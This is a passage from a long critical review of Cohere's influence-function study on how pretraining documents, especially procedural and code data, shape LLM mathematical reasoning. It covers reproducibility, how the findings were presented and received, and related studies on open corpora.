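To check that documents from code datasets contained code, the researchers took the 7B model's 5,000 most influential documents for each reasoning question and classified the 500 that appeared most often across the questions. The vast majority were code, compared with a small fraction of randomly chosen documents.

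The researchers concluded that code is important for mathematical reasoning. But the 500 documents that appeared most often at the bottom of the rankings, where documents were estimated to make the models' answers less likely, were also mostly code. The source ratios were almost the same at the bottom as at the top, with StackExchange and code over-represented in both.

A source can dominate both ends of a ranking without having any effect on average. Suppose influence scores followed a bell curve centred on zero for every source, but the curve for code were 20% wider. Code documents would then be 4.6 times as likely as others to score more than three of the other sources' standard deviations above zero, and 4.6 times as likely to score that far below it. Adding more such code would still have no effect on average. Larger gradients can't be the simple reason for such a spread, because the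 researchers had corrected these rankings for gradient size. The result suggests that code affects the same parameters as the maths answers, sometimes in a helpful direction and sometimes in a harmful one.

The researchers don't report the sum of the scores of all the code documents for each question, which would have estimated their net effect. They say that code "strongly" influences performance on reasoning tasks but leave open what kind of code has a positive influence and what kind a negative one. Until someone answers that, the rankings don't support the stronger claim that code teaches models to reason.

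StackExchange and code were also over-represented for the reasoning control questions, so whatever made those sources influential was not specific to working out an answer. By contrast, ArXiv & Markdown, which includes scientific papers, was over-represented for the real reasoning questions but much less so for the controls. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this source may truly influence reasoning. Similarly, Wikipedia was over-represented for real factual questions but much less so for questions about invented places, as one would expect if the method were detecting useful facts.

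### Training with and without code

Training models with different amounts of code tests more directly whether code helps on balance. Ruis and colleagues cite one such experiment by another team at Cohere, which included their co-author Acyr Locatelli. In *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025, first released as a preprint in August 2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained models of 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters. At the smaller size, a model that started on code and then switched to mostly text scored 8.8% higher, in relative terms, on reasoning benchmarks than one trained only on text. The corresponding gains were 8.2% for a model that started on an equal mixture of code and text and 3.2% for one that stayed on that mixture throughout.

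The 11 benchmarks cover reasoning in ordinary language, such as answering questions, completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to. They have no category for mathematics, so the result provides little evidence about arithmetic or slope calculations.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) tested arithmetic in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They trained models of 374 million parameters on 132 billion tokens, varying the share of code from 0 to 90% and using five random seeds for each mixture. In another version, they added code without removing any text. More code improved arithmetic and tasks with a formal output, such as translating a sentence into logical notation, but it could make the models worse at tasks that depend on grammar or factual knowledge. The models were much smaller than Cohere's, but the experiment provides causal evidence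 that code can help with calculation.

By contrast, the newest experiment found that models trained with standalone code, such as functions and scripts, scored 14.38% lower on average on maths benchmarks than models trained without it. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, trained both sets of models from a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. They replaced the removed code with more of everything else, so the total amount of training stayed the same. The loss was greatest on hard problems, at 22.64% on the competition problems in MATH and 47.16% on OlympiadBench. On the school word problems in GSM8K, the models trained with code scored 0.4% higher.

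The two results may be compatible because the experiments replaced code with different kinds of text. Petty and colleagues used ordinary English web pages, which contain little maths. Zhao and colleagues used a mixture that included more maths, so they were partly comparing code with text that teaches the subject directly. Code could be better preparation for arithmetic than an average web page but worse than a maths textbook. The questions in the Cohere study are also simpler than those in GSM8K, where code made almost no difference.

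The experiments also define code differently. Aryabumi and colleagues classed StackExchange threads and Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with explanation, as "code-adjacent" data, and left StackExchange out of their text-only corpus. Zhao and colleagues put this mixed material in a separate category and used it to train both sets of models. They argue that earlier studies may have credited code with gains that came partly from text combining code, explanation and maths.

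In the Cohere study, StackExchange has the largest ratios for reasoning questions, ahead of code files. Ruis and colleagues discuss StackExchange together with code, but a StackExchange page may have been influential because it poses a problem and explains a solution, in code or in equations. Such a page fits the definition of procedural knowledge better than most programs do.

Zhao and colleagues tested a related idea by replacing part of their maths data with more structured maths text, without increasing the total amount of maths. To find this text, they trained a simple classifier to tell code from other writing and ran it on their maths documents. The documents it selected averaged 4.4 steps of derivation, compared with 3.4 in the original maths data, and were about five times as long. Average maths performance rose by 17.56%. Performance rose by 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench,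 but fell by 6.29% on GSM8K.

The gains on hard problems support the view that text with its steps laid out helps models reason, although the selected documents' greater length may also have contributed. The loss on GSM8K is a reason to be cautious about applying that view to the easy questions in the Cohere study. Zhao and colleagues never removed the mixed code and text, so they have not shown directly that it helps. To test that, they would need to train a model without pages like those on StackExchange and keep everything else the same.

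## Which findings outsiders can check

Outside researchers can't rerun the study because Cohere has not released its corpus or the exact models. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this in a reproducibility statement at the end of the paper and list what they published instead. Outsiders can use that material to re-analyze the correlations in detail, but for most of the other findings it includes only examples or nothing.

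### What the researchers published

The paper, its supplement and an online demo provide:

- all 200 queries, with the completions the models wrote;
- the keywords for the first search for answers;
- the prompts that Command R+ received when it searched for reasoning steps and labelled the top documents;
- the correlation between the influence scores for every pair of queries, as a table of 100 by 100 for each model;
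- documents that contain answers or reasoning steps, and some of the 20 documents that show how to find a slope;
- results from the comparison between Cohere's code and a public implementation.

The demo lets a reader pick a query and see the rank, score and full text of some of its top and bottom documents. It has only about 80 documents, although the researchers said they were working on adding more. The supplement is also selective, so if four documents contain 6 − 4 = 2, for example, it includes one. Readers can confirm that a published document contains what the researchers describe, but they can't tell how typical it is.

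The appendix prints the search prompts for the reasoning questions but not for the factual ones. This probably matters little, because the researchers read every hit themselves, so a loose prompt could not have inflated the count of answers found for the factual questions.

Outsiders should be able to resolve some inconsistencies in the paper by checking the released completions. For example, the paper prints two versions of the 7B model's answer about Everest. One puts the mountain in the Himalayas and gives its height only in feet. The other puts it between Nepal and Tibet and gives the height as 8,849 metres, with 29,029 feet in brackets. Influence scores depend on the exact wording. The top-ranked quiz also gives the height in metres with feet in brackets, so if the researchers scored the second version, shared wording may have helped the quiz reach first place.

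Readers can also mark the answers themselves. The 7B model apparently got only 27 of its 40 reasoning questions right, or 68%, despite the 80% rule for choosing tasks. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score that low or lower on 40 questions about 4% of the time. The low score could be due to chance, to questions harder than the 100 used for the accuracy test, or to stricter marking by the researchers.

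### The public version of the 35B model

The reproducibility statement refers to c4ai-command-r-v01, a public model that Cohere made by further training the study's fine-tuned 35B model. It lists no public counterpart for the 7B model.

The public model, *c4ai-command-r-v01*, is licensed only for non-commercial use, according to its Hugging Face page. Users must also accept an acceptable-use policy, according to the OSAI Index, and give Cohere Labs (formerly Cohere For AI) their contact details before they get access. In August 2026 Cohere Labs still offered a compressed version on similar terms, with each parameter stored in 4 bits. That version is fine for running the queries but less suitable for calculating gradients.

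The study used a base model and a fine-tuned model that had not yet been trained further. The public model can't substitute for either, and the OSAI Index found no public checkpoint from before fine-tuning.

The public model could help show how many of the nats in a worked solution come from its wording. An outsider could run the released completions through it and record the probability of each token. If the digits contributed almost none of the nats, the lower influence per nat for reasoning questions would be weak evidence about where the numbers came from. The public model's extra training will have changed the probabilities, so the result would be only a rough guide to the model in the study.

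Outsiders could also use the public model to check the correlations approximately. The correlation between two queries should roughly match the influence of one completion on the other. Calculating that influence doesn't require the 5 million documents, only some text for estimating the curvature, and open web text might be enough. If the results resembled the released correlations, the pattern would probably come from the completions and the model, and depend little on which documents the researchers sampled. Outsiders would have to write their own code, because Ruis and colleagues found that the public implementation can't handle models above about 1 billion parameters.

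### What Cohere has not released

The researchers did not publish the 5 million documents or any identifiers for them, so nobody outside Cohere can look up what the sample contained. Cohere also has not published the full corpus, its size or the share that came from each source.

In the web post, Ruis and colleagues mention that one pretraining document comes from RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi built and has partly released. Wikipedia and StackExchange are also public. An outsider could therefore collect similar text, and probably some of the same pages, but would not know the proportions in which Cohere mixed its sources or how many copies of each page the models were trained on.

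Neither the paper nor the web post lists the influence scores among the released material. The billion scores would take up about 4 gigabytes at four bytes each. With the scores and a source label for each document, outsiders could recompute the correlations, the totals per nat, the power laws and the over-representation of code without reading the documents. Publishing the scores and labels would reveal some of the corpus's make-up, which may be a reason not to.

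The curvature estimates are also private. They would take up roughly 280 gigabytes for the 7B model and 1.3 terabytes for the 35B model, and would be of little use without the base models.

The researchers say their code is part of a larger internal system and "cannot be released publicly". They started from kronfluence, a public implementation of EK-FAC, and describe the changes that let it run on larger models. The two programs' scores agreed almost perfectly on GPT-2, and the supplement lists each program's top three documents for 32 queries, with their scores. GPT-2, Wikitext-2 and kronfluence are all public, so anyone can closely reproduce the kronfluence half of this comparison. The numbers won't match exactly unless the fine-tuned weights are the same, and the researchers did the fine-tuning on Cohere's internal infrastructure.

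This is a serious attempt to make up for the missing code, and it makes a programming error in the basic method unlikely. But it can't reveal mistakes in steps used only for the large models, such as sampling documents or handling two versions of the same model.

Cohere does not appear to have released anything more about the study. Its web page for the paper by Ruis and colleagues has the abstract and a link, but no data or code.

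Cohere generally says little about its training data. Cohere (2026) describes it as a "proprietary mix of datasets" that includes public information and data the company developed itself. Besides the 200-gigabyte collection that probably predates Command R, Cohere's *Data Statement* lists an unfiltered collection of about 3 terabytes, which the company used for models that turn text into numerical representations. markding, the Hugging Face user who asked for better documentation, reported that the related Command R+ was among the five least open of more than 30 models in an index he helped maintain. According to the OSAI Index (2025), the model card for Command A Reasoning, a later Cohere model, contains no information on training data.

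Under EU law, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of models already in use in the EU have until 2 August 2027, according to *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (PYMNTS, 2025). Command R dates from March 2024, so Cohere may have to publish a summary for it by then. Like Cohere's summary for the newer Command A+, it might show which sources the company used, but not what fraction of the corpus the study sampled.

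### Finding by finding

The table separates what an outsider can calculate from what the researchers show in selected examples.

| Finding | Outsiders can recompute or test | Outsiders can inspect selected examples of | Outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores correlate for similar reasoning questions | Averages, thresholds and counts of pairs | No examples needed, as all the queries are public | The correlations themselves |
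| The two models' scores barely correlate | Nothing | Nothing | The whole result |
| Influence per nat is lower for reasoning | Roughly how the nats are spread across a completion, using the public 35B | Scores for documents in the demo | The totals for each query |
| Influence is slightly more concentrated for reasoning | Nothing | Scores for documents in the demo | The power-law fits |
| Answers often rank high for facts and rarely for reasoning | How reliably the search prompts find reasoning steps in other text | Documents with answers | The absence of further answers |
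| Some reasoning steps are in the sample but rank low | Nothing | One document for each step | Their ranks and how common they are |
| Influential documents often show procedures | How Command R+ labels other text | Some of the slope documents | The label counts and the number of slope documents |
| Code and StackExchange are over-represented | Nothing | Nothing beyond individual documents | The ratios |
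| Removing influential examples harms a model | The tests on GPT-2 | Nothing | The DROP and RACE tests on Cohere's own model |

The result comparing the 7B and 35B models has to go in the last column because each released table compares queries within one model. The correlations between the two models' scores are a separate calculation.

The correlations within each model are much easier to re-examine. The paper is inconsistent about which outside queries set the threshold for each task, but a reader can try every version and see how many pairs pass. The released tables should also show why the paper's p-values imply negligible correlations for most pairs of factual queries while the average for the 7B model is 0.06. A minority of pairs with much higher correlations could explain the difference. The averages in one of the paper's figures also leave out pairs whose correlation was not significant,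 which would raise the average if many pairs were close to zero.

A more ambitious re-analysis could test how much procedure and formatting each contribute to the correlations. The questions (5 − 3) * 12 and (4 − 2) * 15, which have a correlation of 0.94, both involve multiplying by 2, and their answers are worded identically apart from the numbers. The questions (5 + 6) * 10 and (6 + 10) * 6 have a correlation of 0.49, and their answers word the multiplication differently. Two pairs aren't enough to separate the effects of a shared calculation and shared wording, but an outsider could record both features for each of the 190 arithmetic pairs. High correlations among pairs with the same wording but no shared calculation would count against memorised steps as the explanation. Because all the pairs come from the same 20 questions, the analysis would have to treat the questions, not the pairs,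 as the independent observations.

The most important claim that outsiders can't test is that the top 500 documents contain almost no answers to the reasoning questions. A reader can confirm that a quiz gives the height of Everest by looking at the quiz, but confirming that an answer is missing requires checking all 500 documents. If Command R+ missed a step in one of them, nobody outside Cohere could find that step.

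Outsiders can measure how often the study's search misses reasoning steps. Cohere has made the weights of Command R+ available, and the paper includes the prompts. Someone could insert steps such as 62 − 19 = 43 into ordinary web pages and source files, ask Command R+ to find them, and count the failures. The study only compared Command R+ with the keyword search, which would not reveal steps that both methods tend to miss. A high failure rate would weaken the 35B model's result of 0% for reasoning, though it might affect the factual search too.

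Outsiders could also run the labelling prompts on random pages from an open corpus. This would give the baseline that the researchers' label counts lack, though only a rough one, because Cohere's corpus may contain more code than the open corpus.

Outsiders can repeat the GPT-2 retraining tests more fully than any other part of the study. Each test takes 90 runs of a small model, with five runs for each combination of three ways of choosing examples and six numbers of examples. Repeating the second test would show which of the paper's two conflicting descriptions of it is right. The paper lists most of the training settings but not the learning rate, so small differences in the results would not be surprising.

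### Repeating the study and testing its claim

Only Cohere can repeat the study on the same data. A second random sample of 5 million documents would show how much the rankings and source ratios depend on which documents were sampled. It would not answer the objection that the models learned their maths from documents too rare to appear in the first sample, because the second would probably miss them too.

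A targeted search would be better for that. Cohere could search its whole corpus for the text of each reasoning step, such as 62 − 19 = 43, and calculate influence scores only for the documents it found. Searching for a string takes far less computation than calculating a gradient for every document, and the rarer subtractions should have a manageable number of matches. The objection would be much weaker if these documents ranked no higher than other arithmetic pages, but the study's main conclusion would be in doubt if they ranked near the top.

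The paper's title is about large language models in general, but its evidence comes from two models that one company trained on the same data. Researchers can look for the same patterns without Cohere's cooperation in any model whose developer has published both the weights and the pretraining corpus. They can also change a model's pretraining data and train it again, which measures effects that influence scores only estimate. *Rewriting History* (2025) provides a recipe with public code for doing this.

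Testing an open model can't settle whether Cohere's own results are right, and checking those results can't settle whether other models behave the same way. If an open model retrieved its arithmetic answers, Cohere's models might still use a general procedure, because they were trained on different text and may have seen more worked solutions. Finding the same pattern in an open model would support the general claim, but a mistake in Cohere's figures could still go unnoticed.

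An independent team could use the released queries, keywords and prompts to run a close comparison on an open model. It could ask the same 20 slope questions, search the top documents in the same way, and publish the full rankings and documents. The team would first need to check that the model can answer the questions, because the researchers chose the tasks to suit the abilities of Cohere's models. It would also have to score the open model's own completions instead of the released ones. If those completions were laid out differently, the correlations could change even if the model had learned to find slopes in the same way.

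## How the result was presented and received

Most people will know the study from its title, abstract or someone else's summary. Ruis and colleagues worded the result more strongly in some places than in others, and some popular summaries make stronger claims than the researchers ever did.

### The claim from title to web post

| Where | What the researchers claim | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
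| Title | Procedural knowledge in pretraining "drives" reasoning | Reasoning and large language models in general |
| Abstract | The models' approach is "unlike retrieval" and more like a generalisable strategy | Two models and three simple mathematical tasks |
| Introduction | The models learn to apply procedures from documents with similar reasoning | The same two models, within one mathematical task at a time |
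| End of the discussion | Reasoning without a form of retrieval "appears possible", "in principle" | Some reasoning by language models, with retrieval possible in other cases |
| Web post, main finding | The approach "looks unlike retrieval" | Language models in general |
| Web post, conclusion | The idea that models reason by retrieval is "not always true" | At least some cases |

The title states a general rule, while the end of the discussion claims only that a language model can reason from procedures. One convincing example is enough to support the second claim. The 35B model's slope questions are a reasonable candidate, and the weak result on linear equations doesn't undermine them. The general rule needs evidence from other developers' models, from other kinds of reasoning, and from experiments that change the procedural text in pretraining and measure the effect on reasoning.

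The weaker claim is also less surprising, because researchers already had reason to think that neural networks can learn general rules. Ruis and colleagues cite research on grokking, in which a small model trained on an artificial task first memorises its examples and only later gets new ones right. The Cohere study adds evidence about commercial models and the ordinary text they were trained on.

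The word "drives" also appears in the researchers' list of findings, where procedural knowledge "drives influence on reasoning traces". The title omits "influence", which turns an estimate about two finished models into a statement about where reasoning comes from. The researchers put quotation marks around "caused" when explaining their method because they are only estimating which training examples caused a completion, but the title doesn't indicate that the result is an estimate.

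The researchers are inconsistent about how much formatting matters. In the paper, they say that formatting seems to drive "some" of the correlation between similar questions, and the reasoning procedure "most" of it. In the web post, they credit a combination of the two without saying which matters more. The web post's claim is safer, because they never measured how much each contributes.

In the discussion, the researchers raise the best objection to their conclusion, that the models may rely on documents too rare to appear in the sample. They explain why they think this is unlikely, and add that research of this kind can provide only "evidence, and not proof". They also say they are not claiming that contamination is harmless or that language models reason robustly. The abstract gives the number of tokens sampled but does not mention that the sample leaves room for the opposite conclusion.

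Ruis's first-person web post is bolder than the paper in some places and more candid in others. It states its main finding about language models in general, whereas the abstract's conclusion is about the models in the study. The post ends by crediting surprising capabilities to scaling up next-token prediction, but the study compared only two model sizes and did not test which abilities appear with scale.

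Ruis also concludes that the team found "no evidence" of models relying on the answers to simple reasoning steps, when "little evidence" would have been accurate. Earlier in the post, she reports that such answers appeared in the top 500 documents for two arithmetic questions. She has a good reason to discount one of them, because the worksheet containing 5 − 3 = 2 was highly influential for many other questions too. For the other question, the documents containing the steps ranked 67th and 83rd, and she gives no specific reason to discount those.

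She expected to find retrieval, so the team is unlikely to have designed the study to favour procedural knowledge. Her surprise gives less assurance that they didn't interpret the results generously afterwards. For example, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for facts, which the researchers hadn't expected, and they offered an explanation without testing it.

The post also gives more prominence than the paper to a limit on the result. Ruis writes twice that the team found no evidence of models generalising from text about one kind of reasoning to a similar kind, such as from linear equations to slopes. The researchers mention in half a sentence of the paper's introduction that their findings are limited to procedures within the same mathematical task.

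Given this limit, "generalisable" in the study means that a strategy works for new numbers in the same type of problem. The strategy may not even extend to new letters, since the 35B model had trouble with unknowns other than x. The test for transfer was also narrow, because each model had only two reasoning tasks and so allowed just one comparison between tasks. Differences in the layout of the answers might also have hidden some transfer.

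### The advice on pretraining data

Based on the result, Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could improve reasoning by choosing text that demonstrates procedures for many kinds of problem, instead of trying to cover every case. In the introduction they write that "we may not need to" cover every possible case, but in the discussion they write that "we likely do not need to". The web post also has the more cautious version near the top and the more confident one in its conclusion.

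The researchers did not train a model on text chosen this way, so their advice is a hypothesis. Choosing pretraining data usually means replacing a lot of text, so the effect depends on what the developer removes as well as what they add. This may be why experiments comparing training with and without code found different effects on maths.

The introduction and the summary at the top of the web post both recommend "high-quality" data, but the researchers did not measure quality. Some of the influential documents might well fail a developer's quality filter. Ruis calls one of them, which calculates a slope in Java, "messy". If such documents help models reason, strict filtering could remove some of the text the advice is meant to favour.

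Other results narrow the advice further. The study found no sign of transfer between tasks, so a developer would still need text on each kind of problem, even if not on each case. If a fact must appear often in the training data for a model to memorise it, as the researchers suggest, a developer who removed repetitive text to make room for worked solutions might end up with a model that recalls fewer facts. Because the models could already do the tasks, the study contains no evidence about what text would teach a model to solve problems it can't yet solve.

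Ruis gives another reason for the advice. She expects a model to memorise answers that occur too often in its training data, and she thinks contamination probably improves scores on the contaminated benchmark while making reasoning less robust in general. The study did not test this.

### From preprint to conference

Ruis and colleagues did not soften their main claim before publication. The title stayed the same from the November 2024 preprint to the April 2025 conference. The summary figure's caption includes the sentence about procedural knowledge driving influence on reasoning traces in both the first preprint and the March 2025 revision. The conference listing uses the revised paper's abstract, which includes the phrase "unlike retrieval".

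ICLR 2025 accepted 3,704 of 11,603 submissions (32%), and nearly every submission received at least three reviews. Only 213 accepted papers were oral presentations, so a poster was the usual format and does not suggest a lukewarm decision.

Acceptance means the conference judged the work good enough to present. It doesn't confirm that the rankings are correct, because checking them would require access to Cohere's private corpus.

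### What sceptics and admirers can take from it

Ruis presents the result as evidence against approximate retrieval, the view that models look up the intermediate steps of a solution. The study does provide evidence against this view for arithmetic with small numbers.

Sceptics of machine reasoning can still argue that models retrieve patterns. A model might have stored a template for slope problems, recall it whenever a question gives two points, and fill in the numbers. By the study's definition, the model would have learned this template from procedural knowledge, because it came from formulas and worked examples, but a sceptic could just as fairly say the model is retrieving a pattern. The influence scores don't distinguish between these descriptions, and the effect of formatting on the correlations fits the template account well.

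Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "retrieval" means, and both sides could accept the same facts about the models. They would still differ over what to expect on unfamiliar problems. A model that has a template should fail when a question needs the steps in a different order, while one that has a general procedure should adapt, at least sometimes. The study doesn't help settle this because every slope question had the same form.

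Sceptics can also point to earlier research on how brittle model reasoning is. Ruis and colleagues cite several such studies, including a 2022 study led by Yasaman Razeghi on how often numbers and other terms occur in pretraining data. They accept the studies' shared finding that language models reason better about problems similar to those common in their training data. Ruis argues in the web post that this is compatible with her result, because a model may use procedures for some kinds of problem and retrieval for others. She adds that models without tools "clearly don't do formal reasoning", in the sense of applying a program to variables.

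This reconciliation is plausible, but it makes the general thesis hard to refute, because a supporter can explain any counterexample by saying the model relies on retrieval for that task. To avoid this, supporters would have to specify in advance which tasks a model should solve by procedure, and the study gives no rule for that beyond its three examples.

Admirers have a good argument for the study's method. Ruis and colleagues examined the pretraining data, which, as Ruis points out, most studies that interpreted brittle reasoning as a sign of retrieval did not do. A model that fails when someone rewords a question may have memorised the original or learned the procedure imperfectly, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

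If the search for answers had found documents containing the sums at the top of the arithmetic rankings, as it found documents with the height of Everest for that question, sceptics would have been right to cite this against the study. It did not, so the result deserves some weight in the study's favour, at least for arithmetic.

Machine Learning Street Talk interviewed Ruis for the podcast episode *How Do AI Models Actually Think?* (2025). The episode description calls the research "groundbreaking" and presents the question as whether models primarily rely on retrieval or develop procedural knowledge. The word "primarily" allows for both, which is closer to the paper's idea of a spectrum than a simple choice between reasoning and memorising.

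The interview also covered questions outside the study. The works that Machine Learning Street Talk lists for roughly the second half of the episode concern compositional generalisation (whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways), what counts as an agent, and whether language models understand implied meaning.

Researchers who work on influence functions have been more reserved. Sindlinger and colleagues complained that the Cohere study never checked the relevance of its highly ranked documents. This is a little harsh, since Ruis and colleagues searched those documents for answers and procedures, and the factual questions gave them a partial check on whether the method finds relevant text. But they had no documents that they knew in advance should rank high for a maths question. The criticism concerns how much to trust the rankings, and it applies equally to conclusions that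 favour procedures and those that favour retrieval.

### Popular summaries against the measurements

In their answer search, Ruis and colleagues found a complete set of steps outside the top documents for only one question. This is little evidence that the models ignored answers in their training data, though they come close to claiming this when they argue that the answers to many reasoning traces are in the sample but "just not highly influential".

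A document can also rank low even if the model learned from it, because adding another copy of a sum the model has already memorised would barely change it.

Chang and colleagues found something similar with facts. Some influential passages did not state the fact but reinforced the model's priors about the type of relation in the question, or about common names and entities. Influence matched stated facts more closely as models grew and trained on more text, so a missing answer is somewhat more informative for a 35-billion-parameter model than for a small one. Even so, the search found no answer for most of the facts that the 35B model recalled correctly, although the model must have learned them from some text. A more accurate summary is that documents containing the answers to the maths questions rarely ranked among the most influential documents in the sample.

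A community article on Hugging Face, dated two days after the preprint, makes several claims that the study does not support. The writer credits the study with a "novel influence tracing method". Grosse and colleagues developed the method, and the Cohere study's contribution was to apply it to reasoning.

The article also states that pretrained knowledge drives reasoning "more than previously thought". The study has no earlier estimate for comparison and doesn't measure how much of a model's reasoning comes from pretraining. The researchers left out the influence of the fine-tuning data, so they could not compare pretraining with fine-tuning.

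According to the article, models also "rely heavily" on procedural patterns. The closest measurement in the study is the influence of individual documents, which was usually lower for reasoning than for facts after the researchers divided it by the completion's information content in nats. Models could still rely heavily on many procedural documents together, but the researchers did not add up the influence of all such documents. The study had no human subjects, so it also doesn't support the article's comparison with how people learn to solve problems early in life.

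*Mike's Daily Paper*, a newsletter, covered the study in July 2025 and raised the question of whether language models genuinely "understand" or are "sophisticated parrots" of their training data. Ruis and colleagues mention this debate in their introduction, but they did not test whether models understand. A model that had learned to write out slope calculations from many worked examples could fit either description.

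The newsletter also suggests adding code to pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues gave this idea some support by listing "evidence for code being important for mathematical reasoning" among their findings. But code was over-represented at both ends of the rankings, so the study can't show whether adding more would help.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in LLMs*, a page on the DAIR.AI Academy website, is a short and accurate summary of the study. It describes the research as an attempt to understand how models generalise by looking at the documents that influence their outputs. It reports that the influential documents for reasoning tasks contain procedural knowledge, such as formulas or code that show how to reach a solution. The study's abstract makes a slightly narrower claim, saying that the documents "often" contain such knowledge and that the tasks were simple maths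 problems.

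## Later tests on open training data

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Cohere study on an open corpus, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Several groups have run related experiments on text that anyone can download. The two closest studies scored pretraining documents for models about the size of Cohere's 7B. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared social reasoning with science questions and factual knowledge. Chang and colleagues, whose preprint came out a month before the Cohere study's, looked mainly at facts but also included arithmetic.

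| | Cohere study | OLMo3-7B study (Matlin) | C4 study (Chang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Command R, 7B and 35B | OLMo3-7B | An 8B model the researchers trained |
| Pretraining text | Private | Dolma 3, public | English C4, public |
| Documents scored | 5 million | 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion | All 365 million |
| Questions | 100 for each model | About 17,000 from four benchmarks | 5,415 facts, plus other tasks |
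| Main results based on | Correlations and top-ranked documents | Averages over 576 groups of documents | The ten top-ranked passages per question |

### Scores for groups of documents

OLMo3-7B comes from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data along with the weights. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) explains that the team needed such a model because influence estimates are informative only if researchers can confirm that the model trained on the documents.

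Matlin and colleagues used a set-up similar to the Cohere study's, taking document gradients from the base model and query gradients from the fine-tuned one. They calculated influence with Chang and colleagues' TrackStar method instead of EK-FAC.

The researchers sampled differently, drawing up to 10,000 documents from each of 576 groups in Dolma 3. The groups combine 24 topics, such as literature and software development, with 24 formats, such as documentation and question-and-answer forums, all assigned by a classifier. According to the project page, the largest group is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a random sample would contain almost nothing from the small ones. Because the samples don't reflect group size, a group's average score doesn't show how much the group contributed in total.

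Matlin and colleagues averaged the scores within each group because they consider single-document scores "too brittle for reliable standalone claims", citing earlier research on how fragile influence functions are in deep networks. Averaging reduces random error. If the random error in one document's score were 20 times the true difference between two groups, comparing one document from each group would reveal almost nothing. Averaging 10,000 documents per group would make the error 100 times smaller, so the difference would be five times the error in each average.

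Averaging removes only errors that vary independently from document to document. If customer-support pages score high on a benchmark because both are written as short exchanges between people, every page has the same advantage, so it remains in the average. Formatting causes a similar problem for the correlations between Cohere's slope questions.

The researchers used four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA asks about people's feelings and motives in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge asks science questions that require reasoning. The other two are sets of social-science and STEM questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions that mostly test knowledge. For each benchmark, they calculated a profile of 576 average scores, and they correlated the profiles.

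SocialIQA's profile correlated at most 0.22 with any other. The other three profiles correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, although a figure caption gives the lower end as 0.53. Literature and everyday social life supported SocialIQA, while technical documentation supported the other three.

This is similar to the Cohere finding that different kinds of question draw on different kinds of text. But it counts against treating reasoning as a single category, because ARC-Challenge, the later study's other reasoning benchmark, had a profile like those of the two knowledge benchmarks. The Cohere results on slopes and small sums may therefore be weak evidence about reasoning in other subjects, although the Cohere study's title refers to reasoning in general.

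The study doesn't address the main question of the Cohere study. The researchers averaged over thousands of questions, so they didn't measure whether two questions of the same type share influential documents. They also didn't search for documents that contain the answers. Their 576 groups leave out Dolma 3's dedicated sources of code, maths, scientific papers and Wikipedia pages, which include the kinds of text that were most influential in the Cohere rankings.

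Their warning about single documents applies most directly to the Cohere results that depend on exact ranks, such as the search of the top 500 documents for answers. Pages stating the height of Everest came near the top, so the ranks can't be pure noise, but noise could still push many useful documents below rank 500. The source ratios and the counts of labelled documents are more reliable because they combine thousands of documents.

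### Making the model forget

Matlin and colleagues also tested their scores by unlearning, which is further training that makes a model forget chosen text. For each of the 24 topics, they made OLMo3-7B forget the documents with the most influence on a benchmark and, separately, random documents from the same topic. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's data page, gives the numbers as 200 influential documents and 1,000 random ones. Using three random seeds per topic gave 72 comparisons for each benchmark.

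| Benchmark | Extra accuracy lost by forgetting influential documents (median, percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores identified documents that mattered for SocialIQA, even though the random sets were five times as large. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones, possibly in part because the dedicated maths and science sources were absent. Science reasoning is closer to maths than social reasoning is, so the test does not support relying on influence rankings for mathematical reasoning, which the Cohere study investigated.

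Like influence scores, unlearning concerns small changes to a finished model, so it can't show which documents first taught the model a skill.

The researchers repeated the work on two other open models, Comma v0.1 and DCLM-Baseline, each with its own public corpus. They report that forgetting was again selective, but that which groups were influential depended on the model and its corpus. This is a reason to expect the details of the Cohere rankings, such as the prominence of StackExchange, to differ for other developers' models.

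### Do recalled facts look like retrieval?

The Cohere comparison assumes that documents stating a fact are among the most influential when a model recalls it. Chang and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale by ranking every passage in their 8B model's pretraining data, so they could not miss an important document through sampling.

For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of the ten most influential passages, out of 365 million, stated the fact. This supports the Cohere assumption, and the cut-off is far stricter than the top 500 of 5 million. Another model judged whether each passage stated the fact, and a manual check found that about one in eight of its judgments was wrong.

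The passages that most influenced the model often did not state the fact being tested. In a one-step training test on Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.52% on average, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's top ten.

Some of the top passages show what else can help:

- For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.
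- For the native language of a Dutch writer, it says that he was born in Amsterdam.
- For the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, it is a recording credit for an orchestra from Amsterdam.

The Gerlaw City passage has the right form but the wrong content, much like a worked slope calculation with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues took documents of that sort as a sign that their models were not retrieving answers to maths questions. But a model can only answer whom Disneyland is named after by recall, and a document of the same sort still ranked first. Finding such documents therefore doesn't show whether a model is using a general strategy or retrieving an answer. The Cohere study's argument has to rest on how much less often the answers appeared for maths questions than for factual ones.

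### Common facts and unknown facts

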